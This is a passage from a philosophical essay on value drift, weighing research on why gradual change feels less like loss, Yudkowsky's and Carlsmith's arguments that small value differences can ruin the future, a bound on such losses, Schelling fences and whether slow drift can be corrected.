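Smith quotes Simon Blackburn, who thinks the hope of proving that nasty people are above all unreasonable is a philosophers' fantasy. He also quotes and rejects Lewis's claim that it won't help to "juggle terms" by calling the requirement a "rational necessity". But Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of the kind he needs. If there are none, he says, our moral judgements are strictly speaking false, unless we revise what we mean by them.

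If Smith is right, successors who stopped caring about pain would be making an error that good arguments could in principle correct. But the principle about pain would be what made them wrong, and it would apply to them whether or not anyone in our time had believed it. If Blackburn is right, they might understand everything and still not care. Smith says people devoted to etiquette don't really think those who ignore it are mistaken. They say "He isn't one of us" and keep away. If we have only a fixed standard, our complaint against our successors is of the same kind, though much more depends on it.

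A fixed standard also gives us no reason to prefer today's values to yesterday's. Someone in 1700 could have used the values of 1700 as the standard and concluded that nearly every later change would be a loss. To show that our values are better than theirs, we would have to point to something else, such as facts they didn't know or arguments they would have accepted.

None of this obliges the peaceful man to take the pill. He can refuse to become a murderer without having an argument that would persuade one. But a slaveholder could use the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would make him an abolitionist, and to explain what was wrong with his choice, we would have to discuss slavery itself.

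## Why gradual change feels less like loss

The 2013 remark that gradual change feels as if we had simply changed our minds implies that people mind a change less when it comes slowly, even if it ends in the same place. In a similar folk tale, a frog leaps out of boiling water but stays in slowly heated water until it cooks. Researchers have tested small versions of the idea on people, using weather charts, jars of pennies and coloured dots. The results are mixed, and the experiment that came closest to a direct test has not held up.

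### Getting used to the weather

Gradual change may feel less like loss because people compare the present with the recent past, so their baseline moves with the change. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019) argue in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* that unusual temperatures soon stop seeming remarkable, and that this may keep the public from noticing climate change.

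A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose summers get 0.05 degrees warmer every year for 60 years, and people compare each summer with the average of the previous five. Summers soon seem 0.15 degrees too warm and never seem worse than that, even though they end up three degrees warmer than at the start. If all three degrees came at once, the first summer would seem three degrees too hot. The second would seem 2.4 degrees too hot, because the average would now include one hot summer, and by the sixth people would find the heat normal. The yearly surprises add up to nine degrees in both cases, but when the change is gradual each one is too small to notice.

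A moving baseline hides a slow change from the beginning and a sudden one after a few years. It could explain why people living through a slow change feel no alarm, but it would also make the world seem normal to the survivors of a sudden change. Getting used to something is also different from not minding it, since someone who no longer remarks on the heat may still sleep badly.

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people on whether a change seems worse when it merely looks sudden. Some participants saw a chart of a town's yearly temperatures, and others saw a chart showing only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers generated the two sets of data with matching correlations, so that neither chart showed a stronger trend. People who saw the lake chart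 still thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the temperature had changed more, which the researchers had not expected. The results were similar with real lake and temperature records.

The difference was moderate, at 0.4 of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. A follow-up with 398 people suggested that this happens because people think they see a sudden change when a lake goes from freezing most years to freezing rarely, even if the odds of a freeze fell steadily.

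This is fairly good evidence that apparent suddenness makes a change seem bigger, but it doesn't show which group judged the town correctly. People may underrate slow changes or overrate changes that look sudden. If they overrate sudden ones, that bias could make us too frightened of sudden replacement without making us too relaxed about drift.

### Wrongdoing in small steps

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tried to test whether people tolerate bad behaviour more readily when it gets worse slowly. In the first of their four experiments, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a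 jump to about $14. The other half saw the estimates climb by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. Both groups then saw the same estimates for the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of these and the abrupt group 24%.

Participants in that experiment earned a little money for each estimate they approved and risked a fine if a random check caught them approving a bad one. In a later experiment with 148 people, some received a flat fee instead, and the gradual group still approved more of the inflated estimates (31% versus 16%). In another, 65 people earned a dollar for each correct judgement, and the corresponding figures were 19% and 3%.

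The remaining experiment is the most relevant to a moving baseline. After 12 rounds of approving or rejecting estimates of the money in a jar, 74 people made their own, and earned money only if they came within 10% of the true amount. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. If that result were sound, seeing the estimates rise gradually would have changed how much people thought was in the jar, as well as what they were willing to approve.

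In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* page, which covers where the paper's data came from, Bazerman said he had lost faith in the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of one representative experiment, which did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results.

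An argument about the future of civilisation shouldn't rest on percentages from a paper that one of its two authors has disowned, even though one failed replication can't prove that an effect doesn't exist.

Research on people's own misconduct is not much more helpful, because its findings conflict. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Welsh and colleagues had 73 students solve maths problems for small cash prizes. Students cheated more when the temptation grew by steps than when it came all at once. The researchers thought this was because small misdeeds are easier to justify. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments with the opposite result. Participants were more likely to commit serious corruption if they could do so straight away than if they had started with minor corruption. The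 payoffs were the same in both conditions, so they could not explain the difference. Perhaps people find it easier to override their conscience once, for a large bribe, than repeatedly while working up to one.

Both findings could hold for the tasks studied, but neither supports a general rule that people will accept in small steps what they would refuse all at once.

### Concepts that stretch

Sometimes people keep using a word while changing what they apply it to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In later experiments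 this happened even when the researchers had warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they had asked students to be consistent and offered the most consistent a bonus.

In another of the experiments, on moral judgements, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected proposals for research on human volunteers. Some proposals were harmless, such as asking people to list cities they would like to visit. Others were revolting, and some were doubtful, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it cures itching. When the revolting proposals became rare, students rejected more of the doubtful ones. They presumably still wanted to stop unethical research, but they now counted more proposals as unethical.

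Levari and colleagues also compared gradual and abrupt change, with 37 students in three groups. The share of blue dots stayed the same for one group, fell in stages over 150 dots for another, and dropped from 50% to 6% at once for the third. The gradual and abrupt groups both broadened their idea of blue by about the same amount, 15.9 and 15.3 respectively on the statistical model's scale. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −4 to 5.3, so the experiment can't rule out a real difference of up to a third of the effect. With only about a dozen students per group, it was unlikely to detect a small difference.

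This result counts against the idea that standards slip only when change is slow. It fits the temperature model better, in which people get used to the new conditions either way. But the researchers recorded only whether students called each of the 800 dots blue. Those answers show how far the students' standards shifted, but not whether the abrupt group was startled when the blue dots disappeared. Being startled may be much of what makes a sudden change feel like a disaster.

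For value drift, it matters whether concepts also shrink when bad things become more common. In a further experiment, 22 students became stricter about what they called blue as blue dots became more common. If moral concepts work the same way, a society in which cruelty was spreading might come to call fewer things cruel. Anyone appointed to watch for unwelcome drift would face the same risk, since their own standard could shift too. But the ethics-board experiment did not test whether moral concepts shrink, because it made unethical proposals rarer, not more common.

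The effect may also depend on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many earlier studies, mostly on visual search, found the opposite. People looking for something rare, such as airport security staff, tend to miss it more often and become more reluctant to call a doubtful object a target. If cruelty became rare, people might apply the word to milder acts, or they might stop noticing real cruelty. We can't safely predict which from experiments with dots.

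### When slow change feels like decline

People also often feel that slow change is making things worse. Levari and colleagues point out that modern societies have made great progress against poverty, illiteracy, violence and infant mortality, yet most people believe the world is getting worse (they cite a 2015 YouGov survey). These improvements took many decades, so if slowness were enough to make a change feel harmless, we would expect people to be indifferent to them or mildly pleased.

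Stretching concepts may be part of the explanation, as they suggest. If violence falls by half while people come to count twice as many kinds of act as violent, they may see as much violence as before. That explains why people miss an improvement, but not why they think things are getting worse. They may think so because they remember their youth too fondly or hear more bad news than good. They might also have in mind things that really have got worse, since a question about "the world" covers far more than poverty and crime.

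Even so, a change can take fifty years and still feel like a loss, as elderly people's complaints about manners show. The last fluent speakers of a dying language are often heartbroken, even though their communities may have taken a century to give it up. They still have the old standard and can see that their grandchildren don't. The grandchildren may feel nothing, which is easy to mistake for evidence that slow change is painless.

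Slow change in a single person can also feel like loss. Dementia may take ten years to turn a kind woman suspicious and spiteful, with no violence and no single day on which her family could say that she had gone, yet none of them thinks that she has changed her mind. Other slow changes are easier to accept. A man of sixty may share hardly any opinions or enthusiasms with the student he once was, and his old friends will say that he has grown up. They would grieve if a head injury had changed him as much in an afternoon, but the dementia case suggests that speed alone doesn't explain the difference.

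### What the feeling might be responding to

The comparison suggests that the number of years has little to do with why we accept the changes in the man of sixty. We assume that he changed by having children, losing arguments and reading books, and that he could explain most of the changes. Dementia changes a person just as slowly, but not through experiences that he could give as an explanation.

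The feeling might also respond to continuity, meaning that each stage overlaps heavily with the one before. We say that Latin changed, since it turned into Italian without any generation being unable to talk to its parents, but that Etruscan, which people spoke in Italy before Latin spread, died, since it has no living descendant. Yet Virgil could not have read an Italian newspaper. If he wanted people to go on reading his poems with ease, he lost that as surely as an Etruscan poet did, but if he wanted his people's language to have some descendant, he got his wish. How much continuity is worth depends on what the earlier people cared about, so we can't judge it from the feeling alone.

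Consent is another possible explanation. Many people who aren't troubled by the change from Latin to Italian are angry that French schools once punished children for speaking Breton, though the shift from Breton to French was also slow. The absence of killing may matter too, since most of the sudden replacements we can think of are conquests or massacres.

Lastly, the feeling might respond to nothing except a baseline that has moved, as it may when we look back on Greek honour.

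An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could describe a world that ends up full of Bostrom's contented drudges and give different people different accounts of how it got there. The change would take either a year or a thousand years, and people would either choose it freely or have it imposed on them by rulers. Nobody would die in any version. Suppose readers rated how bad the story was from 0 to 10, and the average was 8 for both imposed versions and 4 for both chosen ones. Consent would then have made a large difference and speed none. Researchers could also ask separately whether anyone in the story had been wronged and how good the final world was, because the version might affect readers' answers to the first question but not the second. None of the experiments described above varied speed and consent separately in this way.

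### Explaining a feeling is not refuting it

Someone who holds the outcome view might use this research to make what philosophers call a debunking argument. The argument is that slow change feels harmless because our baseline moves, and it would feel just as harmless if the change were terrible. So the feeling is no evidence that slow change is harmless, and we should ignore it.

The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that slow change is harmful. Suppose a woman trusts a bridge only because her father told her it was safe, and then learns that he says this about every bridge. She has lost her reason for trusting it, but the bridge is no more likely to collapse than it was before he spoke.

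Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that some slow change would be a serious loss. If people would be equally likely to feel calm about it either way, their calm leaves the chance at 50%. If instead they would feel calm about 90% of harmless changes and 60% of harmful ones, their calm lowers the chance to 40%. The feeling would then be weak evidence that the change is harmless, and we should not ignore it. The feeling is completely debunked only if it is no more likely when the change is harmless than when it is harmful, and none of these studies shows that.

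True beliefs have causes too, so a belief's causes undermine it only if they have nothing to do with what makes it true. If our calm about gradual change turned out to depend on whether people consent to it, the calm would be partly justified, because consent affects whether a change wrongs anyone. But the calm would still be poor evidence about how good the resulting world is.

Our horror at sudden replacement could also be debunked. Hanson has explained the fear of AI successors partly as a prejudice against minds that seem alien, and the lake charts suggest that people may overrate any change that looks abrupt. If explaining what causes our calm about drift is enough to dismiss it, we could dismiss our horror at replacement in the same way. We would then have to judge both drift and replacement by what they do to the things we care about. Under the outcome view, we should do that anyway,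 but someone who thinks drift does little damage could agree.

The moving baseline also has trouble explaining the original remark. It applies to people who have lived through a change or were born after it, but the participants in 2013 were discussing a change that had not happened, so it could not yet have moved their baselines. The remark may be persuasive because we look back at the Greeks, feel nothing, and assume that a future change would feel the same. A moving baseline could explain why we feel nothing about the Greeks, which would give us a reason to distrust the analogy. It could not explain why someone who clearly pictured the drudges' world, with present values intact, would find it acceptable if it arrived slowly enough, and most people do not find it acceptable.

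A larger difference between these experiments and value drift is that drift changes what people ultimately care about. The people who judged the pennies were supposed to want accurate estimates throughout, and the experiment tested whether they would notice inaccurate ones. The students on the imaginary ethics board moved the line between acceptable and unacceptable research, but there is no sign that they stopped caring about the volunteers. Someone who fails to notice a hotter climate may still hate the heat. All of them could in principle discover their mistake by counting the pennies, rereading their earlier decisions or looking up old temperatures. People whose values have drifted may look up the record, see exactly how far they have moved, and be glad of it.

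The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, and several used students at a single university. In each, the same people were present before and after the change. Over many generations, most of the change may come from new people replacing old ones, as Hanson argues, and people born after a change don't have to get used to it. This could make slow change even easier to overlook than the laboratory results suggest. But generations also overlap, so children can learn of complaints about the change from grandparents and old books, while participants in these experiments heard no such complaints.

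## How much is lost when values change a little

Yudkowsky has argued that some small changes in values would do enormous damage. If he is right, a generation whose values differ only slightly from its parents' could still lose most of the good that the future might have held. If small changes always did little damage, people could watch slow drift and stop it once the losses began to mount.

### Removing one ingredient

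In his post *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in reliable detail, including our ideas about how to improve it. Without that inheritance, he expects the future to be dull and pointless. But he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand, and he thinks we will get one if things go well.

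Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that didn't care about contact with reality might feel that it was making discoveries, finding love and helping friends, while doing none of these things. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure this is possible.

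Yudkowsky thinks intelligence alone would give a mind only part of the boredom we value. Any intelligent mind would have a reason to try new things, because it could otherwise miss better options. But someone who cared only about eating well might try fifty restaurants, pick the best and go there every night for the rest of their life. A changing world would give them a reason to keep looking, but only as often as looking was likely to improve their meals. Human boredom makes us want novelty even when the old thing is still the best available.

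Like Hanson, Yudkowsky thinks that people who lose a deep value won't want it back. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists things whose loss, even one at a time, would remove most of the future's expected value, with sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top. He adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only the few things on the list. His claim is therefore compatible with a good deal of drift, since people could change their minds about honour, marriage and religion many times without affecting anything on the list. But "boredom" covers more detail than the word suggests, such as our not wanting to get bored with breathing.

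### The most that a small difference can cost

Yudkowsky's minds have values close to ours and yet produce futures that we would hate. A short proof shows when that is possible.

Suppose we and our successors each score every future they could bring about, and our scores for any one future never differ by more than *e* points. If they choose the future they score highest, we will score it at most 2*e* points below our own favourite.

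1. Our score for Y is at least their score for Y minus *e*, because the two standards differ by at most *e* on Y.
2. Their score for Y is at least as high as their score for X, because Y is their favourite.
3. Their score for X is at least our score for X minus *e*, because the two standards differ by at most *e* on X.

If V is our standard and W is theirs, then V(Y) ≥ W(Y) − *e* ≥ W(X) − *e* ≥ V(X) − 2*e*.

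If our successors' score for any outcome differs from ours by at most *e*, we can lose as much as 2*e*, by our own scoring, when they choose the outcome they score highest. Suppose we score X at 100 and Y at 90, while they score both at 95 and happen to pick Y. We then lose 10 points, although their scores differ from ours by only 5.

The proof requires both sets of scores to be on the same scale. Any scale that leaves our successors' choices unchanged is acceptable, so we can use the one that brings their scores closest to ours.

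The bound is useless when the standards are far apart. In the first example of three futures, they differed by 85 points on Future C, so the bound would have allowed a loss of 170, though the actual loss was 95. But the bound does show that a change in values can't be ruinous if it changes the score of every possible future only slightly. A change that looks small can be ruinous only if the standards differ greatly on some future we haven't thought to compare, or if it is one of many changes that add up.

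Small changes in values can add up to a large loss. Suppose each generation scores possible futures from 0 to 100, and its score for any future differs from its parents' by at most one point. If it chooses the future it scores highest, its parents lose at most two points by their own scoring. But after 50 generations, the scores could differ from the first generation's by 50 points, and the first generation could lose all 100 points by its own scoring.

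By the square-root rule, 50 steps in random directions would leave a typical difference of about 7 points on any given future. But successors are likely to overrate the future they pick by more than that, because they pick the one they score highest.

### Standards that agree until someone pushes them

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well: pleasant experiences, getting what you want, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that the choice between them makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help people by all three. The choice would matter more to a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings. It could fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friends,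 knowledge or freedom. That future might be nearly the best possible by the first account and nearly worthless by the third.

The idea that a small change in values could make the future nearly worthless is an example of extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this fragility. Two standards may agree over a limited range of cases but not over the much larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. A top score by the slightly wrong standard is then no evidence about the score by the right one, so we should expect the optimised future to be about as good as one picked at random. Most random arrangements of matter are worthless, so that future probably will be too.

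The argument for a large loss depends almost entirely on the claim that our standards and our successors' become completely uncorrelated. Suppose there are a million possible futures, and that our scores for them and our successors' scores follow a joint bell curve. If the correlation is 0.9, then by our standards their favourite future will, on average, be 90% as far above the average future as our favourite is. If the correlation is 0.5, it will be half as far above. The correlation would have to fall to zero before their favourite was no better than a random choice. So even a loose correlation would preserve a lot of value, provided it held for extreme futures as well as ordinary ones.

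Agreement about ordinary futures might not extend to the future our successors like best. Suppose they agree with us about nearly every future but wildly overrate one in ten thousand. A million futures would include about a hundred of these, and our successors' favourite would almost certainly be one of them. Someone who compared their values with ours on 300 ordinary futures would probably have found no disagreement.

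Carlsmith accepts that the argument is not airtight and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation fails. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate an even stronger claim, which they call the "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". It states that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. This would be true only if nearly every goal we could write down overrated some future without people, and whoever pursued the goal could reach that future.

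Ordinary moral systems do seem to behave this way. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines near San Francisco that share a track for most of the journey, then end on opposite sides of the map. Someone who wants to maximise happiness and someone who wants to minimise suffering will support the same hospitals, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might remove all life from it to prevent suffering.

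### Two goods that need each other

Suppose a society devotes a share *a* of its effort to friendship and the remaining share *b* to discovery, so that *a* + *b* = 1. We judge each split by √(*ab*), which is highest when the effort is divided equally.

Suppose each generation cares slightly more about friendship than the last. A generation that gives friendship a weight of *w* scores each split as *a* to the power *w*, times *b* to the power 1 − *w*, so its best choice is to set *a* equal to *w*. The table shows how each generation's choice scores by our standard and by the previous generation's, as a share of the best possible score.

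| Share for friendship | By our standard | By the previous generation's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | – |
| 0.6 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The early steps look harmless, but the late ones cause much larger losses. Moving the first tenth of society's effort from discovery to friendship lowers the score by 2% of its maximum, while moving the last hundredth lowers it by 20%.

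The first steps lose so little value because the curve is nearly flat around the best split, where a bit more friendship almost makes up for a bit less discovery. Doubling the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the loss, from 2% to 8%. The bound is much higher than the actual loss here. The first two generations' scores differ by about 15% of our best score on some splits, which gives a bound of 30%.

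The last column shows why people might not raise the alarm in time. Until friendship's share reaches 0.9, no generation thinks its children have lost more than about 4%, but by then 40% has been lost by our standard. The final step is different because a generation that puts 99% of its effort into friendship still wants a little discovery and would be appalled to see it disappear, though its children may abolish it anyway.

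All this depends on multiplying the two goods, which makes each worthless without the other. Suppose we add them, giving friendship a weight of 0.51 and discovery 0.49, and our successors swap the weights. We would put all our effort into friendship and they would put all of theirs into discovery, yet by our standard their society would score 0.49 and ours 0.51, a loss of only 4%.

Real values probably include both kinds. Most people could accept a world with more music and less chess, but no amount of music would make up for having nobody there to hear it. A historian who measured drift by how different two societies looked might be alarmed by the change from chess to music and miss a change that looked much smaller but mattered far more.

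### Small pills and fences

In the table, each generation's values change without anyone's permission, but people may also agree to every step. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi refuses to take the pill that would turn him from a peaceful man into a killer, even for $1 million. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because the money could save lives and he still won't hurt anyone with 99% of his pacifism.

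Gandhi gets the same offer after each pill. Perhaps the original Gandhi would take five pills and stop, because 95% is the lowest level of pacifism at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original's pacifism, and he minds the thought of 90% less than the original did. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi. At one percentage point per pill, that takes 100 pills and earns him $100 million.

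As with the working day that grew by ten minutes a generation, each step is acceptable, but together they lead to an outcome the original Gandhi would have refused. Unlike the generations of workers, Gandhi is the same person throughout and can foresee the next offer.

Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would be turning down $1 million to avoid a change that hardly matters. Alexander suggests that Gandhi build a "Schelling fence". A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on because it stands out, even if it is otherwise arbitrary. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He would then have $5 million and keep 95% of his pacifism.

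A fence works by changing the choice a person later thinks he faces. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night when he has work the next morning. Ten more minutes seem worth it at midnight, and again at ten past. But if he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, he sees that playing on means giving up the only stopping point he is likely to respect, and probably playing until dawn.

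The later Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%, and he may resent the old one as the work of an overly scrupulous man. He can also correctly point out that nothing special happens between the fifth pill and the sixth. The fence holds only if he would lose more by breaking it than he would gain from the next pill, so someone has to be ready to destroy his possessions, and he really will lose them if he breaks his word.

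A society has more trouble than Gandhi finding that friend. The people who build the fence will die, and their successors may drift too. The steps may also remove the fence's defenders. In another of Alexander's examples, a country is 49% atheist and has 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population. The followers of one religion don't object when the government bans three others. The atheists, who hate religion, then outnumber the remaining believers by 49% to 48%.

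Fences also stop good changes. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. This fence protected its supporters' values, as they intended. A fence around boredom or consciousness would be easier to defend, because it is hard to imagine learning anything that would make losing them an improvement, but someone would still have to decide what counts as losing them.

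### Doubts about fragility

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. Carlsmith reports this objection but notes that Yudkowsky has at times made a more general claim. Yudkowsky thought that if an exact description of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes, small random changes to it would quickly destroy the value of what an AI built from it.

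Grace's objection is a good one. Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes something completely, as in the bottom row of the table. Most drift shifts weight from one thing to another, which loses very little value near the top of the table. His examples show that a few changes would be disastrous, but not that most small changes would be, or that drift is likely to lead to the disastrous ones.

The image of a mutated description also assumes that people hold their values in a form where a single wrong character can ruin everything. People who later discussed Grace's objection compared values to faces. Nobody has written down exactly what a human face looks like, but programs trained on photographs can draw convincing new faces without leaving out major features such as the nose. If children learn values from their parents in a similar way, through thousands of examples, they may not leave out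 anything important either.

Defenders of fragility reply that drawing a typical face is different from searching for the image that a face detector scores highest, which may look nothing like a face. Past generations mostly did roughly what their parents did, with copying errors, which is like drawing typical faces. The fact that they survived changes in their values is therefore little evidence about what would happen if a society with enormous power sought the best possible world by its slightly altered values, which is like searching for the highest score.

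Another reason for doubt is that values may saturate, meaning that beyond some amount, more of a good thing adds little value. Suppose the future has 1,000 units of resources, and we score *x* units spent on what we care about as *x* divided by *x* + 1. Successors with strange tastes spend 990 units on things that mean nothing to us and 10 on things we like. We lose 99% of the resources but only about 9% of the best possible score. If every unit counted equally, we would lose 99% of the score too.

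Saturation, where a small amount of what we value is enough to satisfy us, protects us only if our successors spend something on what we value. If they spend nothing on it, the future is worth nothing by our standards. Bostrom's contented workers spend nothing on friendship or art, so saturation would not help there, even if a little friendship were enough for us. Carlsmith mentions saturation mainly as a reason why selfish people might not clash much when there is plenty for everyone. He also asks why we couldn't build AIs whose values saturate too, if saturation helps.

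### Whom could we trust?

If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, this seems to apply to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever, or with living in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's account, a future shaped by their ethics would lose nearly all value. This makes them "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, after the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Even people who agree that pleasure is all that matters might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each might think the others' perfect universe was wasted.

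Carlsmith follows this reasoning to its conclusion. Someone who accepts it can't trust anyone else with the future, because nobody else has exactly the same values. They can't trust their later self either, because their values will change a little when they read a book, fall in love or get indigestion. Their only hope is to become dictator of the universe immediately, but their values will have changed before they finish thinking this through.

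He says clearly that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this. The conclusion is absurd enough to suggest that one of the assumptions is too strong, most obviously the assumption that any difference in values, however small, will be ruinous once someone optimises hard enough. The bound shows why small differences need not be ruinous. If reading a book changes my score for every possible future by at most one point out of a hundred, then the future tomorrow's self would choose scores at most two points below the one I would choose today. Large differences could still be ruinous, and small ones could still add up over a thousand years.

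Hanson and Carlsmith both complain that such arguments prove too much, but Carlsmith, unlike Hanson, leaves open which assumption to give up. People might agree on reflection, though he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He does think plenty of people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, even as dictators.

He also thinks much of the danger depends on assuming there is a dictator. We live alongside people whose perfect universe might appal us, but this usually doesn't matter because none of them can bring it about. A commenter on his essay added that if every new person with different values made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be a disaster. The commenter doubted that we would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though each of us would have a larger share of the power.

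If this is right, drift is less dangerous in a world where many groups share power than in one where a single authority pursues its values without limit. A world government set up to prevent drift would then make the damage worse if its own values drifted. But dividing power helps only if some of the groups want things worth having. Carlsmith imagines a future shared between machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks, which is hardly better than one full of paperclips. Competition between the groups could also end in Bostrom's drudgery.

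### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that very few of the futures we might plausibly reach are nearly as good as the best. If most were, our values could drift a long way without much loss.

"No Easy Eutopia" measures how good a future is by comparing it with a gamble. Extinction scores 0, and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of that excellent future and a 50% chance of extinction, and anything above 0.5 counts as "mostly great". The paper describes a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, with no war and very little suffering, on an Earth restored to natural beauty. It argues that even this future could lose most of the value available, for example by mistreating digital minds or by staying small when it could have filled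 many galaxies.

Their simplest model treats the value of the future as several factors multiplied together, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, only about 7% of the 0.48 scored by one that beats 99.9% of them. A future that scores 0.9 on all five factors gets 0.59, but one that scores 1 on four and 0.1 on the fifth gets 0.1.

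The results depend heavily on the model's assumption that the factors vary independently. A society that treats its animals well may be more likely to treat its digital minds well. If all five factors always moved together, the average future would score 0.17 instead of 0.03, and about 13% of futures would score at least half as much as a future at the 99.9th percentile, compared with about 1.5% when the factors are independent. Neither assumption is realistic, so if the model is otherwise sound, the true figures presumably lie between these.

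Besides using the model, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views into "easygoing" ones, on which many futures are nearly as good as the best, and "fussy" ones, on which few are. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation confined to our galaxy would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because we could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies.

The authors think most versions of saturating values are also fussy, though they look more easygoing. If good and bad things saturate separately, a vast civilisation can reach the ceiling on good things and still lose a lot of value, because even a tiny proportion of bad things adds up across so many stars. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the view is easygoing, but it implies that a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, become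 a mostly great future if we add one pleasant solar system.

A narrow target isn't by itself a reason to keep our values as they are, because we may not be aiming at it now. The paper's list of possible mistakes includes values "drifting into worthlessness", but also a society that preserves early twenty-first-century values and misses what further reflection would have taught it. The paper also points out that religious believers, environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion can each see a moral catastrophe in the present world. A narrow target doesn't mean that we will miss it, either. The paper's estimate of how few futures are mostly great assumes that nobody makes a more serious effort than today to aim for the best, and the paper leaves open whether people will.

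The Better Futures series' measure of value has odd results. If a common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, the measure implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to having that utopia for certain. Many people would refuse this gamble, and they could reasonably treat their refusal as evidence that they hold a more easygoing view. A reply on behalf of the series in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* grants that easygoing views are "not totally doomed".

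According to the same reply, a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren. Our own world with all the pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Someone told that drift had lost us 99% of the achievable value might picture Bostrom's drudges, even if the actual result was a hundred billion happy people who had never wanted to leave the solar system.

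## What slow change allows that sudden change does not

Even if small changes in values can add up to an enormous loss, people whose values are changing over a century can notice, object, bargain with those who welcome the change, and perhaps reverse it. People whom an invader wipes out in a week have no such chance. This is the best practical reason to prefer gradual change, and someone who holds the outcome view can accept it. Suppose a future that keeps our values scores 100 and one that loses them scores 20. If sudden replacement is permanent but people have a 30% chance of reversing a gradual drift in time, the replacement scores 20 and the drift scores 44 on average. The difference comes entirely from the chance of reversal.

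### What correction requires

To correct a drift, someone must still hold the old standard, see that the world is moving away from it, and have the power to act. Villagers whose river is slowly silting up meet all three conditions if they still want boats to reach the village, measure the river's depth, and own a dredger. If any of these is missing, the slowness of the silting doesn't help them.

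Slow change is hard to notice because people's sense of what is normal changes with it. Villagers whose river is slowly getting shallower can solve that problem with a depth gauge. A worse problem is that they may lose the standard by which they judged the change to be bad. If they come to prefer a marsh, the gauge will still show the river getting shallower, but they will no longer object. Any officials whose job is to watch for drift can lose their old standard in the same way.

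People's power to act can also shrink during the change. Suppose ordinary people lose a fixed percentage of their remaining influence over society each year, and can reverse the trend only while they have at least half of their original influence.

| Years until people have | Losing 5% a year | Losing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of their influence left | 4.4 | 22.2 |
| 50% left | 13.5 | 69.0 |
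| 40% left | 17.9 | 91.2 |

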